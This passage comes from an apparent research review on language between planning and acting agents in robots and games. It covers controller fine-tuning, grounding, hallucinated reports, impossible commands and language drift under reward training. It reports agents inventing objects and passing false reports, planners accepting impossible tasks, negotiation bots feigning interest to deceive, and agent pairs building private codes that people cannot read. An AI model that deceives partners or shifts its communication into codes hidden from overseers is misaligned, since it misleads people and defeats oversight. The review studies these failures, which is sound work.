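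Showing the planner more of the current attempt made little difference. On long tasks, it scored between 57.8% and 59.9% whether it saw the last step, the last three, the last five or the whole attempt. The three-step version scored 58.2% here but 52.4% in every other comparison, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

Notes from earlier attempts were more useful. The system tried a task ten times, and a model then wrote two or three bullet points on what the controller could and could not do. These notes raised success on long tasks from 52.4% to 60.0% and on reasoning tasks from 72.6% to 80.3%. They serve a similar purpose to SayCan's value functions, but in words instead of numbers. They also give the best design an advantage unrelated to planning skill, because neither the naive planner nor the controller alone had earlier attempts to draw on.

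Even a controller that moves reliably still needs well-chosen words from the planner. Hu and colleagues tested a scripted controller that carried out recognised commands almost perfectly and did nothing when it could not parse a command. With the full planner, it succeeded about 95% of the time on a set of hard, long tasks, but removing parts of the planning system could reduce that to nearly zero. This controller is an extreme case because it accepts only commands it can parse.

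### A controller can get worse at taking direction

The most surprising result in the study is that the controller got worse after fine-tuning on demonstrations from the same simulator used to test it. The 1-billion-parameter version's success on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. A 3-billion-parameter version reached 52.4% without this fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues think that fine-tuning the controller in the test environment made it less able to follow commands phrased differently from those in its new training data. This is a problem because planners often rephrase their commands. A planner might write "put the banana in the bowl" and, after a failed grasp, "pick up the yellow fruit with your left arm".

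They checked this explanation with a different planner (Qwen3-VL), a different controller ($\pi_{0.5}$) and different simulated tasks. Fine-tuning the controller on a single instruction cut the system's success rate from 73.3% to 32.0%. This test is deliberately severe, since few designers would train on one sentence, but it isolates the cause better than the first experiment. The other main findings also held. The best design scored 83.8%, the naive planner 70.0% and the controller alone 43.3%. Planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3%.

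A controller can therefore improve on the commands it practises while becoming less useful to a planner. Testing it only on its training instructions would miss this problem, but testing it on several rewordings of each would easily find it. In the worst case, a controller ignores the command and does whatever its demonstrations showed in that scene.

### Most robot controllers learn by imitation

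The controllers in this study learned from recorded robot data, and Hu and colleagues leave reinforcement learning of the planner to future work. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) also learn by imitation, which raises the probability of the recorded action given the camera images and the command. RL fine-tuning instead raises the expected total reward. In the version that *PF-RL* (2026) describes, the robot receives a reward of 1 when it completes the commanded task and 0 otherwise. This training can produce movements that nobody demonstrated, but it requires many attempts and a reliable way to detect success.

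The DeepMind results are thus good evidence that words can direct a learned controller, but only indirect evidence about controllers trained by reward. The study did not test whether fine-tuning on reward would narrow the range of commands a controller can follow, as fine-tuning on demonstrations did. Sufficiently varied training commands might prevent this.

The two kinds of training can also be combined. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that learns by imitation, partly from recordings of earlier robots practising with RL. Each recording is labelled for speed, quality and mistakes, so the model can learn from poor attempts without copying them when asked for good ones. The model matched separate RL-trained specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour.

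Commands in words let people teach the same system new tasks without steering the robot's arms by remote control to produce new demonstrations. The training data contained no robot episodes of loading an air fryer, so a person talked the robot through it with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a planner to imitate the recorded instructions. Across five such tasks, the robot did about as well with this planner as with live coaching.

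Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. Ai and colleagues caution that because there is so much training data, it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new.

### Looking ahead before giving an order

A planner can also use more computation on difficult choices. The planner in *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) searches through possible subtasks when it is unsure of its first answer. It proposes several subtasks, and an image model predicts what the scene would look like after each. Another model grades the predicted scenes on a five-point scale. The planner keeps the best few subtasks, extends each with another subtask, and repeats the process. A final model reads the remaining sequences and writes the command, which need not be one of the candidates.

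The controller learned from 40,115 hours of human demonstrations and other recorded robot data, and the grading model learned to recognise the correct next step in annotated recordings, so neither was trained with reward.

On four long household tasks, with ten trials each, the controller alone succeeded in 11 of 40 trials (27.5%). Adding a planner without search raised this to 18 (45.0%). Four of the seven extra successes came from cooking tomatoes and eggs, where the controller alone never succeeded. The difficulty was adding salt, because salted eggs look like unsalted eggs and a controller with no record of the step tended to add salt again or leave it out. The planner kept a written record of what the robot had done.

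This explains why memory helped so little in Hu and colleagues' tests. Everything that mattered on their tables was visible, so the planner could usually see what it had already done. A kitchen task involving salt is only partially observable, because the planner can't see whether it has already added the salt, so a written record is useful.

Cai and colleagues tested search on making milk tea, sorting books and cleaning a room. Across the three tasks, search raised the number of successes from 16 to 23 out of 30 trials, a difference of about two standard errors. In a separate test on book arrangements that were not in the training data, the planner chose the correct next subtask 50.0% of the time without search and 74.0% with it. When it predicted and graded only one step ahead, it chose correctly 57.5% of the time, so most of the benefit came from looking further ahead and from the final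 rewrite.

### Learning what to say from what works

If a controller responds unpredictably to wording, a planner can learn by trial and error which words work. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, do this without changing the controller. First, a model describes each stage of videos of the robot, and the planner learns to produce similar descriptions. Another model then rewrites a sequence of these descriptions in 16 ways, varying the verbs and the names of objects, and the robot tries them. A rewording's improvement is its success rate minus that of the original instruction. For example, if the original succeeds in 4 attempts out of 10 and the rewording in 7, the improvement is 0.3. The planner trains on the most successful versions.

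In the environments used for training, the full system improved the controller's performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. Training on the descriptions without the search also helped there, but in other environments the controller did worse than with the original instruction, so an accurate description of what a robot is doing is not necessarily a good command.

Rewording an instruction can do harm, so the system rewords only when it predicts that doing so will help. Jeong and colleagues set the threshold for this prediction using cases in which rewording had lowered success. If they allow a 10% error rate, the system should reword the instruction in at most about 10 of every 100 situations where rewording would hurt. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

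Other systems train both levels. In *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026), the high level is a selector that learns to pick sentences from a document supplied with the game, rather than write its own. The game is a grid world with monsters and items, and the document changes from one episode to the next. Every ten steps, the selector scores each sentence against the current state and chooses one. A small frozen language model has already turned the sentences into vectors, and the low-level policy receives the chosen vector along with its observations. The selector's reward is the total reward that a learned model predicts for those ten steps, plus a small bonus if the states the agent visits have vectors similar to the sentence's.

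With two monsters and simply worded goals, the system won 60% of games, compared with 50% for the best earlier method, which reads the whole document at once. With more natural wording, the system won 30% and the earlier method 24%. A search program with a perfect copy of the game won 83%, which shows that much higher win rates are possible.

Zhang and colleagues' method worked about equally well when it kept each sentence for 5 to 20 steps. It did slightly worse at 40 steps and noticeably worse when it chose a new sentence at every step. With Hu and colleagues' timers, shorter intervals generally improved performance but required more calls to the planner. This difference may be because Hu and colleagues' controller was already trained, while Zhang and colleagues' low-level policy had to learn to act as its instructions kept changing. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a selector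 that picks sentences at random, which would show how much of the performance comes from the choice of sentence rather than the rest of the training method.

### A teacher used once

*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) uses a language model only at the start. Its agent plays TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft in which a player gathers materials and crafts them into a target item. The language model reads 50 example games and writes two short programs. One splits a game into subgoals, and the other checks whether the player has reached a given subgoal. A "manager" network then learns to propose subgoals, and an "employee" network learns to achieve them. Both first imitate about half a million recorded games, then improve through reward by practising in a model of the game.

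SCOPE succeeded in 56% of games and took 3.0 seconds per game. An earlier system that calls GPT-3.5 throughout the game succeeded in 52% and took 164.4 seconds per game. With the stronger GPT-4o, the earlier system reached 58%. SCOPE is much faster, but its networks learned from half a million games of this kind and would need new training data for another game.

Training the manager on reward was essential. An agent with no subgoals succeeded 28% of the time. An employee that followed a fixed list of achievable subgoals succeeded only 24% of the time, because the plan didn't change when it failed one. A trained manager using the same kind of subgoals reached 58%, because it had learned to choose subgoals that this particular employee could achieve. Small improvements in the employee also compound over a series of subgoals. If a game needs five in a row, an employee that achieves each one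 90% of the time finishes 59% of games, and one that achieves each 95% of the time finishes 77%.

The subgoals are lists of items, such as six birch planks, rather than sentences, but their meaning still mattered. When Lu and colleagues swapped a quarter of the item names in the subgoals for other names, success fell to 9%, far below the rate for the agent with no subgoals. They used the same swaps in training and testing, so in the four-room game this would just have been another code for the agents to learn. But in TextCraft the checking program still read the names literally and rewarded the employee for collecting the wrong items.

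### When to change the plan

The stopping rule can also learn from reward. In *HiPER* (2026), a single language model decides at each turn whether to keep its subgoal, writes a new one if not, and picks an action. Training gives each of these decisions its own credit. For keeping or switching, the credit is

$$(y - \beta)\left(V_{\text{replan}} - V_{\text{continue}}\right)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it did not, $\beta$ is the probability it gave to switching, and each $V$ is an estimate of future reward. Suppose replanning is worth 0.7, continuing is worth 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.4. Switching earns $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and keeping earns $-0.4 \times 0.2 = -0.08$, so training makes switching more likely.

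That formula does not depend on how long the subgoal has lasted. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HiPER agents doing household tasks in a text game dropped a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of all turns. At that rate, a subgoal does little more than describe the next action. The paper's method, STAC, adds a small penalty for switching subgoals too soon and another for keeping them too long. With STAC, premature switches fell to 7% of turns and success rose from 83.3% to 91.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, based on three runs per method, is 0.2 to 16 percentage points.

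One HiPER run ended with 1.6% of its output in the required format, so the program could read almost none of its decisions to keep or switch. This seems to be one of the three runs whose final scores averaged 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If so, the agent still completed more than three quarters of its tasks, and the plan it was supposed to follow contributed very little to its success.

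## Are the messages true, and does the receiver act on them?

A good score, like that of the HiPER run with unreadable output, is poor evidence that the words in a system affect its behavior, and it doesn't show that they are true. In the four-room game, a message could fail in three ways, none of which requires an intention to deceive. The scout might report that the target is in the cellar when it is in the kitchen. The scout might tell the hunter to search the attic when the house has no attic. Or the scout might correctly report the cellar, but the hunter goes to the kitchen anyway because the target was usually there in training.

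Each failure needs its own test. To find false reports, a researcher compares the message with the simulator's record of the true state. To find impossible commands, the researcher starts the controller from the same situation many times and counts how often it carries out the command. SayCan's value functions estimate this success rate. To find out whether the receiver uses a message, the researcher changes the message but not the scene and checks whether the receiver acts differently.

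### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) names two properties that are easily confused. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's message changes how it behaves.

The researchers trained pairs of agents by RL on a game in which both see a fresh table of payoffs each round, exchange messages, and then act at the same time. One agent's messages came to predict its next action. In the version with two actions, the mutual information between message and action was 0.20, where 0 means the message reveals nothing about the action and 0.69 means it reveals the action completely. The figure was still 0.20 when the researchers trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. Nothing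 an agent sent could have affected the other agent in those games, so messages can predict the sender's actions, and seem to announce its plans, without influencing the receiver.

The correlation arose because one network produced both the action and the message. To act well, the network has to sort situations by their best action, and it computes the message from the same sorted representation. When a separate network produced the messages, the figure fell to 0.03. The messages were of little use to the receivers anyway, because the payoff table alone predicted the other agent's action about as well.

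To measure whether a receiver acts on messages, Lowe and colleagues propose a metric called the causal influence of communication. They give the receiver every possible message in the same situation and measure how much its action probabilities change. The change was negligible in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

A test of whether the receiver acts on messages must keep the situation fixed while changing the message. Suppose a hunter always obeys "go east" and "go west", but starts half its episodes facing north and half facing south. On hearing "go east", it turns right if it is facing north and left if it is facing south. Across episodes, each message precedes left and right turns equally often, so message and turn are uncorrelated even though the hunter always obeys. With the starting direction fixed, changing the message reverses the turn.

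Deleting the message is a less reliable test than changing it, because a network that never used the content may still fail when it receives a blank unlike anything in its training. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) describes a test that holds everything before delivery fixed, then gives the receiving agent the original message, no message, or a placebo, which is a neutral message in the same format. Comparing the original with the placebo isolates the effect of the content. Separating out this effect can matter a lot, because *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) reports that similar overall scores can come from components that work against each other.

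A receiver can also respond to a message but misread it. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent had a table of 1,024 binary entries and sent the whole table, in a compressed code, to a second agent that had to look up one entry. The message was complete and correct, but the receiver got only 22 of 25 answers right. With up to eight times as much reasoning, it got all 25. Agents that sent the question first and received a single entry back also got all 25, with a much shorter message.

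A true message may not help either. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and the other knows which one the shop delivered. If each reports only the probability that the delivery matches the order, both correctly report 50%, and neither learns anything.

### Correcting a language model with reward

A language model has read "go forward" many times but may not know what the phrase does in a particular environment. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) tried to teach a model this with a method called GLAM. They aimed for what they call functional grounding, in which the model's internal processing of words matches its environment well enough for the model to predict events and reach goals.

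GLAM uses the language model as the policy. At each step, Flan-T5 (780 million parameters) reads the goal, a description of what is in view, and a list of six commands such as "turn left" and "pick up". As in Verco, the probability the model gives to the wording of each command determines how likely the agent is to choose it. Training adjusts the model using the reward for reaching the goal. If the model favours "go forward" when a wall is in the way, the agent wastes steps and earns less reward, so training makes that choice less likely in that position.

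On a mixture of tasks in a text version of a grid world, the agent succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps. A version without language pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. Training with reward also worked better than imitation. When the task was to reach a named object, the reward-trained model succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained to imitate a program that never failed.

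The new skill depended heavily on the wording of the commands. Invented object names, such as "faze dax", reduced success by only 13%. But when Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell by 87%, to 12%. When tested in French, the agent reached the named object 2% of the time, compared with 30% for an agent moving at random.

GLAM was an early demonstration in a text-only world, and it grounds the agent's commands but not its reports. The reward depends on where the agent ends up, and the agent never describes the world to anyone, so training would not correct a false description. An agent could learn to walk to the right door and still misreport which door it was.

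### Reports of things that are not there

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models a household task and a written list of the objects in the scene, asked for a formal statement of the goal, and counted the objects in the answer that were not on the list. In one simulator, 1% of the objects GPT-4o mentioned were invented when the task matched the scene. This rose to 37% when the researchers swapped in a scene with none of the objects the task needed, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

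The models had the correct list of objects in their prompts, so poor vision was not the cause. Most of them produced a plan instead of rejecting the task. Naming the invented objects and asking for a correction helped, but Gemma 2's rate fell only from 53% to 38%. A plan can also be wrong when every object in it exists. When asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, one model planned to turn on the shower instead.

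False reports can do more damage when another agent relies on them. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) had a robot and a humanoid share household jobs in a simulated home, where each saw only its own surroundings. The table shows the results when Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the actions and wrote the messages.

| | No messages | Messages cost a turn | Free messages |
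|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 70.6% | 52.9% | 41.2% |
| Joint decisions in which both chose the same action | 94.1% | 1.5% | 22.4% |
| Messages per episode | 0 | 3.8 | 13.4 |

When the agents could talk, they almost never duplicated each other's work, but they completed fewer jobs. Two other models showed the same pattern when sending a message used up a turn. Duplication may have served as a backup, since one agent can fail to fetch the lamp without harm if the other is also going for it. If they instead divide the work based on a false report, nobody fetches the lamp.

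Dongre and Hakkani-Tür checked whether either of the two agents had seen each object identified in a message. In about two thirds of cases, their method found that neither had. These cases include objects that a plan mentions before anyone has found them, and probably some true reports, so the figure doesn't measure how many statements were false. In one successful episode, the robot reported putting a toy pineapple on a kitchen counter and asked its partner to put the toy food next to it. The method classed two of the four things named in that message as unseen by both agents, although the robot had presumably seen at least three of them.

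The completion rates also need some caution because they can't be fractions of the 80 episodes the paper describes. They would fit 51 episodes, in which case agents completed nine fewer jobs when sending a message used up a turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer false reports.

### Impossible commands

A planner usually gets its task from a person. If it accepts an impossible task, it is likely to pass impossible commands to the controller. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested planners on 1,250 images with 6,069 instructions that they should have declined or asked to clarify. Some instructions named an absent object, some were ambiguous, and some were physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification 39.0% of the time, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which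 Google designed for robots, did so 16.5% of the time.

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 models less likely to decline, perhaps because it gave them more chance to devise workarounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse with reasoning in Chakraborty and colleagues' mismatched scenes, where it invented 36% of the objects it mentioned when it reasoned first and 18% when it didn't. Hu and colleagues found that reasoning helped planners, but they tested them only on possible tasks.

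A prompt that explained when to decline, with a few examples, raised the robot planner's refusal rate from 18.2% to 93.6%. But the test contained no instructions that the planner should have accepted, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. *VLN-NF* (2026), which tests robots on finding named objects in buildings, reports that simply adding a "not found" option can make them give up too early. A robot that sees no cup should often look in the next room, yet Yeke and colleagues count some plans to search first as failures.

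Controllers rarely detect a bad instruction either. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) rewrote the instructions for 40 simulated tasks so that no robot could follow them, for example by naming an absent object or adding a contradiction. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 94.5% of the tasks with valid instructions, and still completed the original task 77.2% of the time with the rewritten ones.

OpenVLA's completion rate fell from 78.7% to 22.5%, but it seems to have often kept attempting the task rather than refusing it. When it failed a task it could normally do, it still moved about 69% as far towards the original object as in a normal run. Hou and colleagues also tried telling the controllers to check the instruction first. With this prompt, $\pi_0$-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the instruction was invalid, but its success with valid instructions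 fell by 38.8 points.

### A new instruction in a familiar scene

A controller that still does the original task after someone changes the words of its instruction may be ignoring them. The clearest test is to give it a different instruction that it could follow. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with LIBERO-CF, which is based on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that researchers often use to fine-tune and test VLAs. LIBERO-CF pairs the familiar layouts with different instructions, such as picking up an object that was only part of the background in training.

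Fang and colleagues first tested the controllers on the original tasks with the instructions removed. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% with instructions. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 96.9%. In one group of tasks, the scene is always the same, so only the instructions identify the task. On that group, both controllers succeeded only about 10% of the time without instructions. They can evidently use language, but they seem to rely on it mainly when the image doesn't already show what the task is.

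*LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result on a different benchmark. A controller trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of trials, and one trained with them succeeded on 47.8%.

With LIBERO-CF's new instructions, $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the right object in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%. In 60.9% of trials, it did the task it had learned for that scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%.

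Some of these failures could reflect a lack of skill rather than a failure to use the words. To find out, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one group of scenes and gave the same new instructions. Average success across three controllers rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object therefore caused many of the failures, but even without it the robots failed more often than they succeeded.

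All these controllers learned by imitation. Training on reward might not prevent the problem, because if each scene always came with the same command, a robot could earn full reward from the image alone. To make the robot use the command, a designer would have to pair the same scene with different commands and reward only the commanded task.

### Giving the command more weight

Fang and colleagues also propose a remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which leaves the trained controller unchanged. CAG calculates one action from the image and the command, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and another from the image alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The difference between them is an estimate of what the command contributes, and CAG multiplies it by a number $\omega$:

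$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega = 1$, this is the ordinary controller. Suppose the robot learned to pick up a cup on its right, and the new command is to pick up one on its left. From the image alone, the arm would move 4 cm to the right. With the command, it would move 1 cm to the right. The command shifts the action 3 cm to the left, which isn't enough to overcome the learned movement to the right. With $\omega = 1.5$, the setting for $\pi_{0.5}$, the result is $4 - 1.5 \times 3 = -0.5$, so the arm moves 0.5 cm to the left.

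If the command makes no difference to the action, the term in brackets is zero and CAG can't help. If $\omega$ is too large, the robot handles objects less accurately.

The action without the command can come from the same controller run without the text, or from a second model trained on images alone. The table shows how each version affected $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-CF.

| | Touched the right object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
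|---|---|---|---|
| Without CAG | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| CAG with the same controller | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| CAG with a second model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

With the version of CAG that uses a second model, the robot did the old task 25 percentage points less often but completed the new one only 8.5 points more often. On a real robot arm, this version raised average task success by 17.2 points.

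Both versions take about 130 milliseconds to compute each set of 15 movements, instead of 80. The second model also raises the memory needed from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes, and training it for LIBERO took about three hours on eight high-end processors.

If people can record more demonstrations, a few may help as much as CAG. Fang and colleagues tested this on four real-robot tasks, with ten trials each. The ordinary controller succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials with no demonstrations of these tasks, and in 22 with two demonstrations of each. CAG raised those totals to 8 and 30, so the two approaches work well together.

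### Ten messages in a row

Small error rates become serious over a long task. Suppose each message is correct with probability 0.95, and the receiver follows it successfully with probability 0.9. A step then succeeds with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$. If the steps are independent, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is

$$0.855^{10} \approx 0.21$$

Perfect messages would raise this only to $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, while a perfect receiver would raise it to $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. In this example, it makes sense to improve the receiver first.

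Checking and replanning can help even more. Suppose a reliable checker looks at the result of each step, and the planner can try again once after a failure. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability $0.145^2 \approx 0.021$. The chance of completing all ten steps rises to

$$(1 - 0.145^2)^{10} \approx 0.81$$

With two retries per step, it is 0.97. If the checker misses one failure in five, a single retry gives only 0.63. These figures also assume that a failed step leaves the situation unchanged, which is true when a robot fails to grasp a cup but not when it drops an egg.

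Real errors often depend on one another. In one of Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's episodes, two agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put them all on a chair. The robot's first message falsely reported that the kettle was already in the entryway. The humanoid had just failed to find the kettle, but it confirmed that this part of the job was done. When the robot then reported that it couldn't find the kettle, the humanoid replied that it was already in the entryway. The agents gave up on the lamp and the backpack, and finally reported that they were putting the kettle on a chair. They completed none of the job, whereas agents without messages had completed 83% of it.

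Errors that persist in this way change the calculation. As an extreme case, suppose a false belief ruins every step in 14.5% of episodes, and every step succeeds in the rest. The average success rate per step is still 0.855, but the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 0.21 to 0.855. Retrying doesn't help, though, because the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

Another agent's agreement is not a reliable check either. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how a group can reach a false consensus when its members repeat one agent's unsupported claim. The humanoid based its confirmation on the robot's message, so the confirmation added no evidence about the kettle. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction, a statistical way of setting confidence thresholds from past cases, to the agents' messages. This could reduce the number of false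 reports, but an agent would still have to look in the entryway to correct one that got through.

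## Do words keep their meaning when agents are trained by reward?

The robot's report about the kettle was false, but "kettle" and "entryway" had their usual meanings, so anyone who looked in the entryway could have corrected it. Training on reward can remove that safeguard by causing language drift. In language drift, agents that start with good English come to use "kettle" for something else, or write strings of words that mean nothing to a person, even as they get better at their task.

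*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of language drift. Structural drift damages grammar, as when a scout writes "cellar cellar target target". Semantic drift changes what words refer to, so that "The target is in the cellar" comes to mean the target is in the kitchen. In pragmatic drift, a sentence is fluent and true, but the partner understands something by it that a stranger would not.

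Suppose the scout in the four-room game can send only four sentences: "I can see the target", "The house has four rooms", "The target is indoors" and "You should go and look". All four are true wherever the target is. The scout and the hunter can still succeed every time by assigning one sentence to each room, but a person listening in would understand every word and have to guess the room. Checking the messages for grammar and accuracy would not reveal the problem, which appears only when someone outside the pair tries to use them.

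### The 2017 negotiation bots

The best-known case of drift comes from Facebook. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided five to seven books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole pile. At the end, each separately entered the agreed deal, and both scored zero if the entries differed. A small neural network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers trained it further, using the value of the items it won as the reward.

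When two such negotiators both learned from reward, they moved away from English and, according to Facebook's *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, developed their own language for negotiating. In one widely reprinted exchange, a bot wrote that balls "have zero to me to me to me to me", and kept repeating the last two words. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that repetition might be a way of counting, so that saying "the" five times would mean wanting five of something. Some news reports said Facebook shut the bots down in alarm. The Independent quoted Mike Lewis giving a more practical reason: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

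To keep the bots speaking English, Lewis and colleagues trained only one negotiator with reward and froze its partner, a copy of the imitation model. After every four reward updates, they gave the learner one update on the human conversations. The learner scored 7.1 against the frozen partner's 4.2, while the imitation model had scored 5.4 against the same partner's 5.5.

The gain from reward training disappeared when the models negotiated with people. The reward-trained model averaged 4.3 points and the imitation model 4.7, because the reward-trained model reached a deal in only 67.3% of its negotiations, compared with 76.5%. It scored slightly more in the deals it did reach, 6.4 against 6.2. Lewis and colleagues state that reward training beat imitation in negotiations with humans, but this is true only if failed negotiations are excluded. The frozen partner kept the language usable, but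 much of what the negotiator learned from it seems to have worked only on that partner. Some negotiators also used readable English to deceive, showing interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it.

### When "punk" means "child"

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no correct version of each sentence to compare with. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) devised a translation game in which each message has a correct version. The first agent reads a French picture caption and writes it in English. The second reads only the English and writes it in German. Before the game, both learned to translate by training on TED talks. During the game, the second agent learns from the correct German caption, and the first agent's reward rises with the probability that the second assigns to that caption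 after reading the message. This training doesn't depend on whether the message is good English, but the researchers can check that afterwards by comparing it with the correct English caption.

The table gives BLEU scores against the correct translations, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German writer learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
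| Both learn, with no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a fluency reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, with a fluency reward and picture matching | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With no constraint, the German score rose by 8.2 points while the English score fell by more than half. Most of the German improvement was possible without drift, since the German writer gained 6.1 points when it was the only agent learning.

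The unconstrained English had both bad grammar and changed meanings. "An old man wearing a black jacket" became "a old teaching black watching", followed by "on the table" and then the word "table" five more times. The second agent still wrote the German word for "man". In one run, the first agent wrote "punk" instead of "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where "child" was correct. Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have settled on the new meaning during the game.

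The fluency reward adds the log probability that a separate language model gives to the first agent's message to that agent's reward. This discourages messages like "table table table", but a fluent sentence can still have nothing to do with the caption. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that reports two elephants and a lion by writing "democracy is a political system". In practice, the agents filled their messages with quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions.

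Picture matching addresses meaning by having another model score how well the message fits the picture that the caption describes. The first agent earns more if the fit is good. Without the fluency reward, picture matching raised the English score only from 12.4 to 14.2. The two rewards together worked better than either alone, and the researchers saw no swaps like "punk" for "child" in messages trained with both. But the method needs a picture for every training example and can check only what a picture shows, so a sentence like "I'll wait by the door until you come back" would be hard to ground in this way.

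The constraints also raised the German score from 24.5 to 27.9. The first agent can choose among about 20,000 words and word pieces at every position, and most of the possible sequences are useless. Keeping the agent close to English probably reduced how many of these it had to try.

### True sentences in a private code

Lazaridou and colleagues used a guessing game instead of translation. The speaker sees two similar clip-art scenes and describes one, and the listener has to pick the one described. After training, people took the listener's place and gave about 400 judgements for each speaker, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

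| How the speaker learned | Success with a co-trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the captioning model | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Reranking captions from a frozen model | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that did best with its own listener was useless to people. In the next three rows with reward, training made the speaker better than a caption-only speaker at communicating with its partner, but worse at communicating with people. If the researchers had looked only at the agents' scores, they would have mistaken this for progress.

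Reranking was the exception. It keeps the captioning model frozen and uses reward only to choose among its captions. The model draws 20 captions for the target scene, and a small network estimates how likely each is to lead a listener to that scene. The best version multiplies this estimate by the caption's original probability. Suppose "Mike is sitting" has probability 0.3 but fits both scenes, so a listener would be right half the time. Its score is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" has probability 0.2 but would lead a listener to the right scene 90% of the time, so it scores 0.18 and the speaker sends it.

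Having the speaker choose among candidate sentences protects grammar well and meaning fairly well, but agents can still turn the choice of sentence into a code. To isolate this problem, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was good English and true. When reward trained only the reranker, which chose the caption, and the listener's language network, the listener agent succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When reward also changed both agents' vision networks, the listener agent's success rate rose to 96%, while that of human listeners fell to 88%.

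In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, but the listener still picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair might have used the caption to mean a yellow hat, or even darker pixels. A speaker with five true captions to choose from can use the choice to convey information that none of them contains.

Reranking also works only if the frozen model generates at least one useful sentence. A captioning model takes the target scene as input, so several of its 20 sentences are likely to help. A general language model with no information about the four rooms could generate 20 fluent sentences that never mention the cellar, and a reranker can only choose among them.

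### Learning from a copy that has drifted only a little

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let agents drift for a short time and then pass on what they have learned by example. The method repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current agents, the students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher that writes messages produce some, and train its student to imitate them, again for a limited number of steps.
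4. Let the receiving student adjust to the new messages.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with little exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so an oddity like using "punk" to mean "child" may be lost when a student learns from its teacher. Consistent with this, a separate language model usually assigned higher probability to the students' English than to their teachers'.

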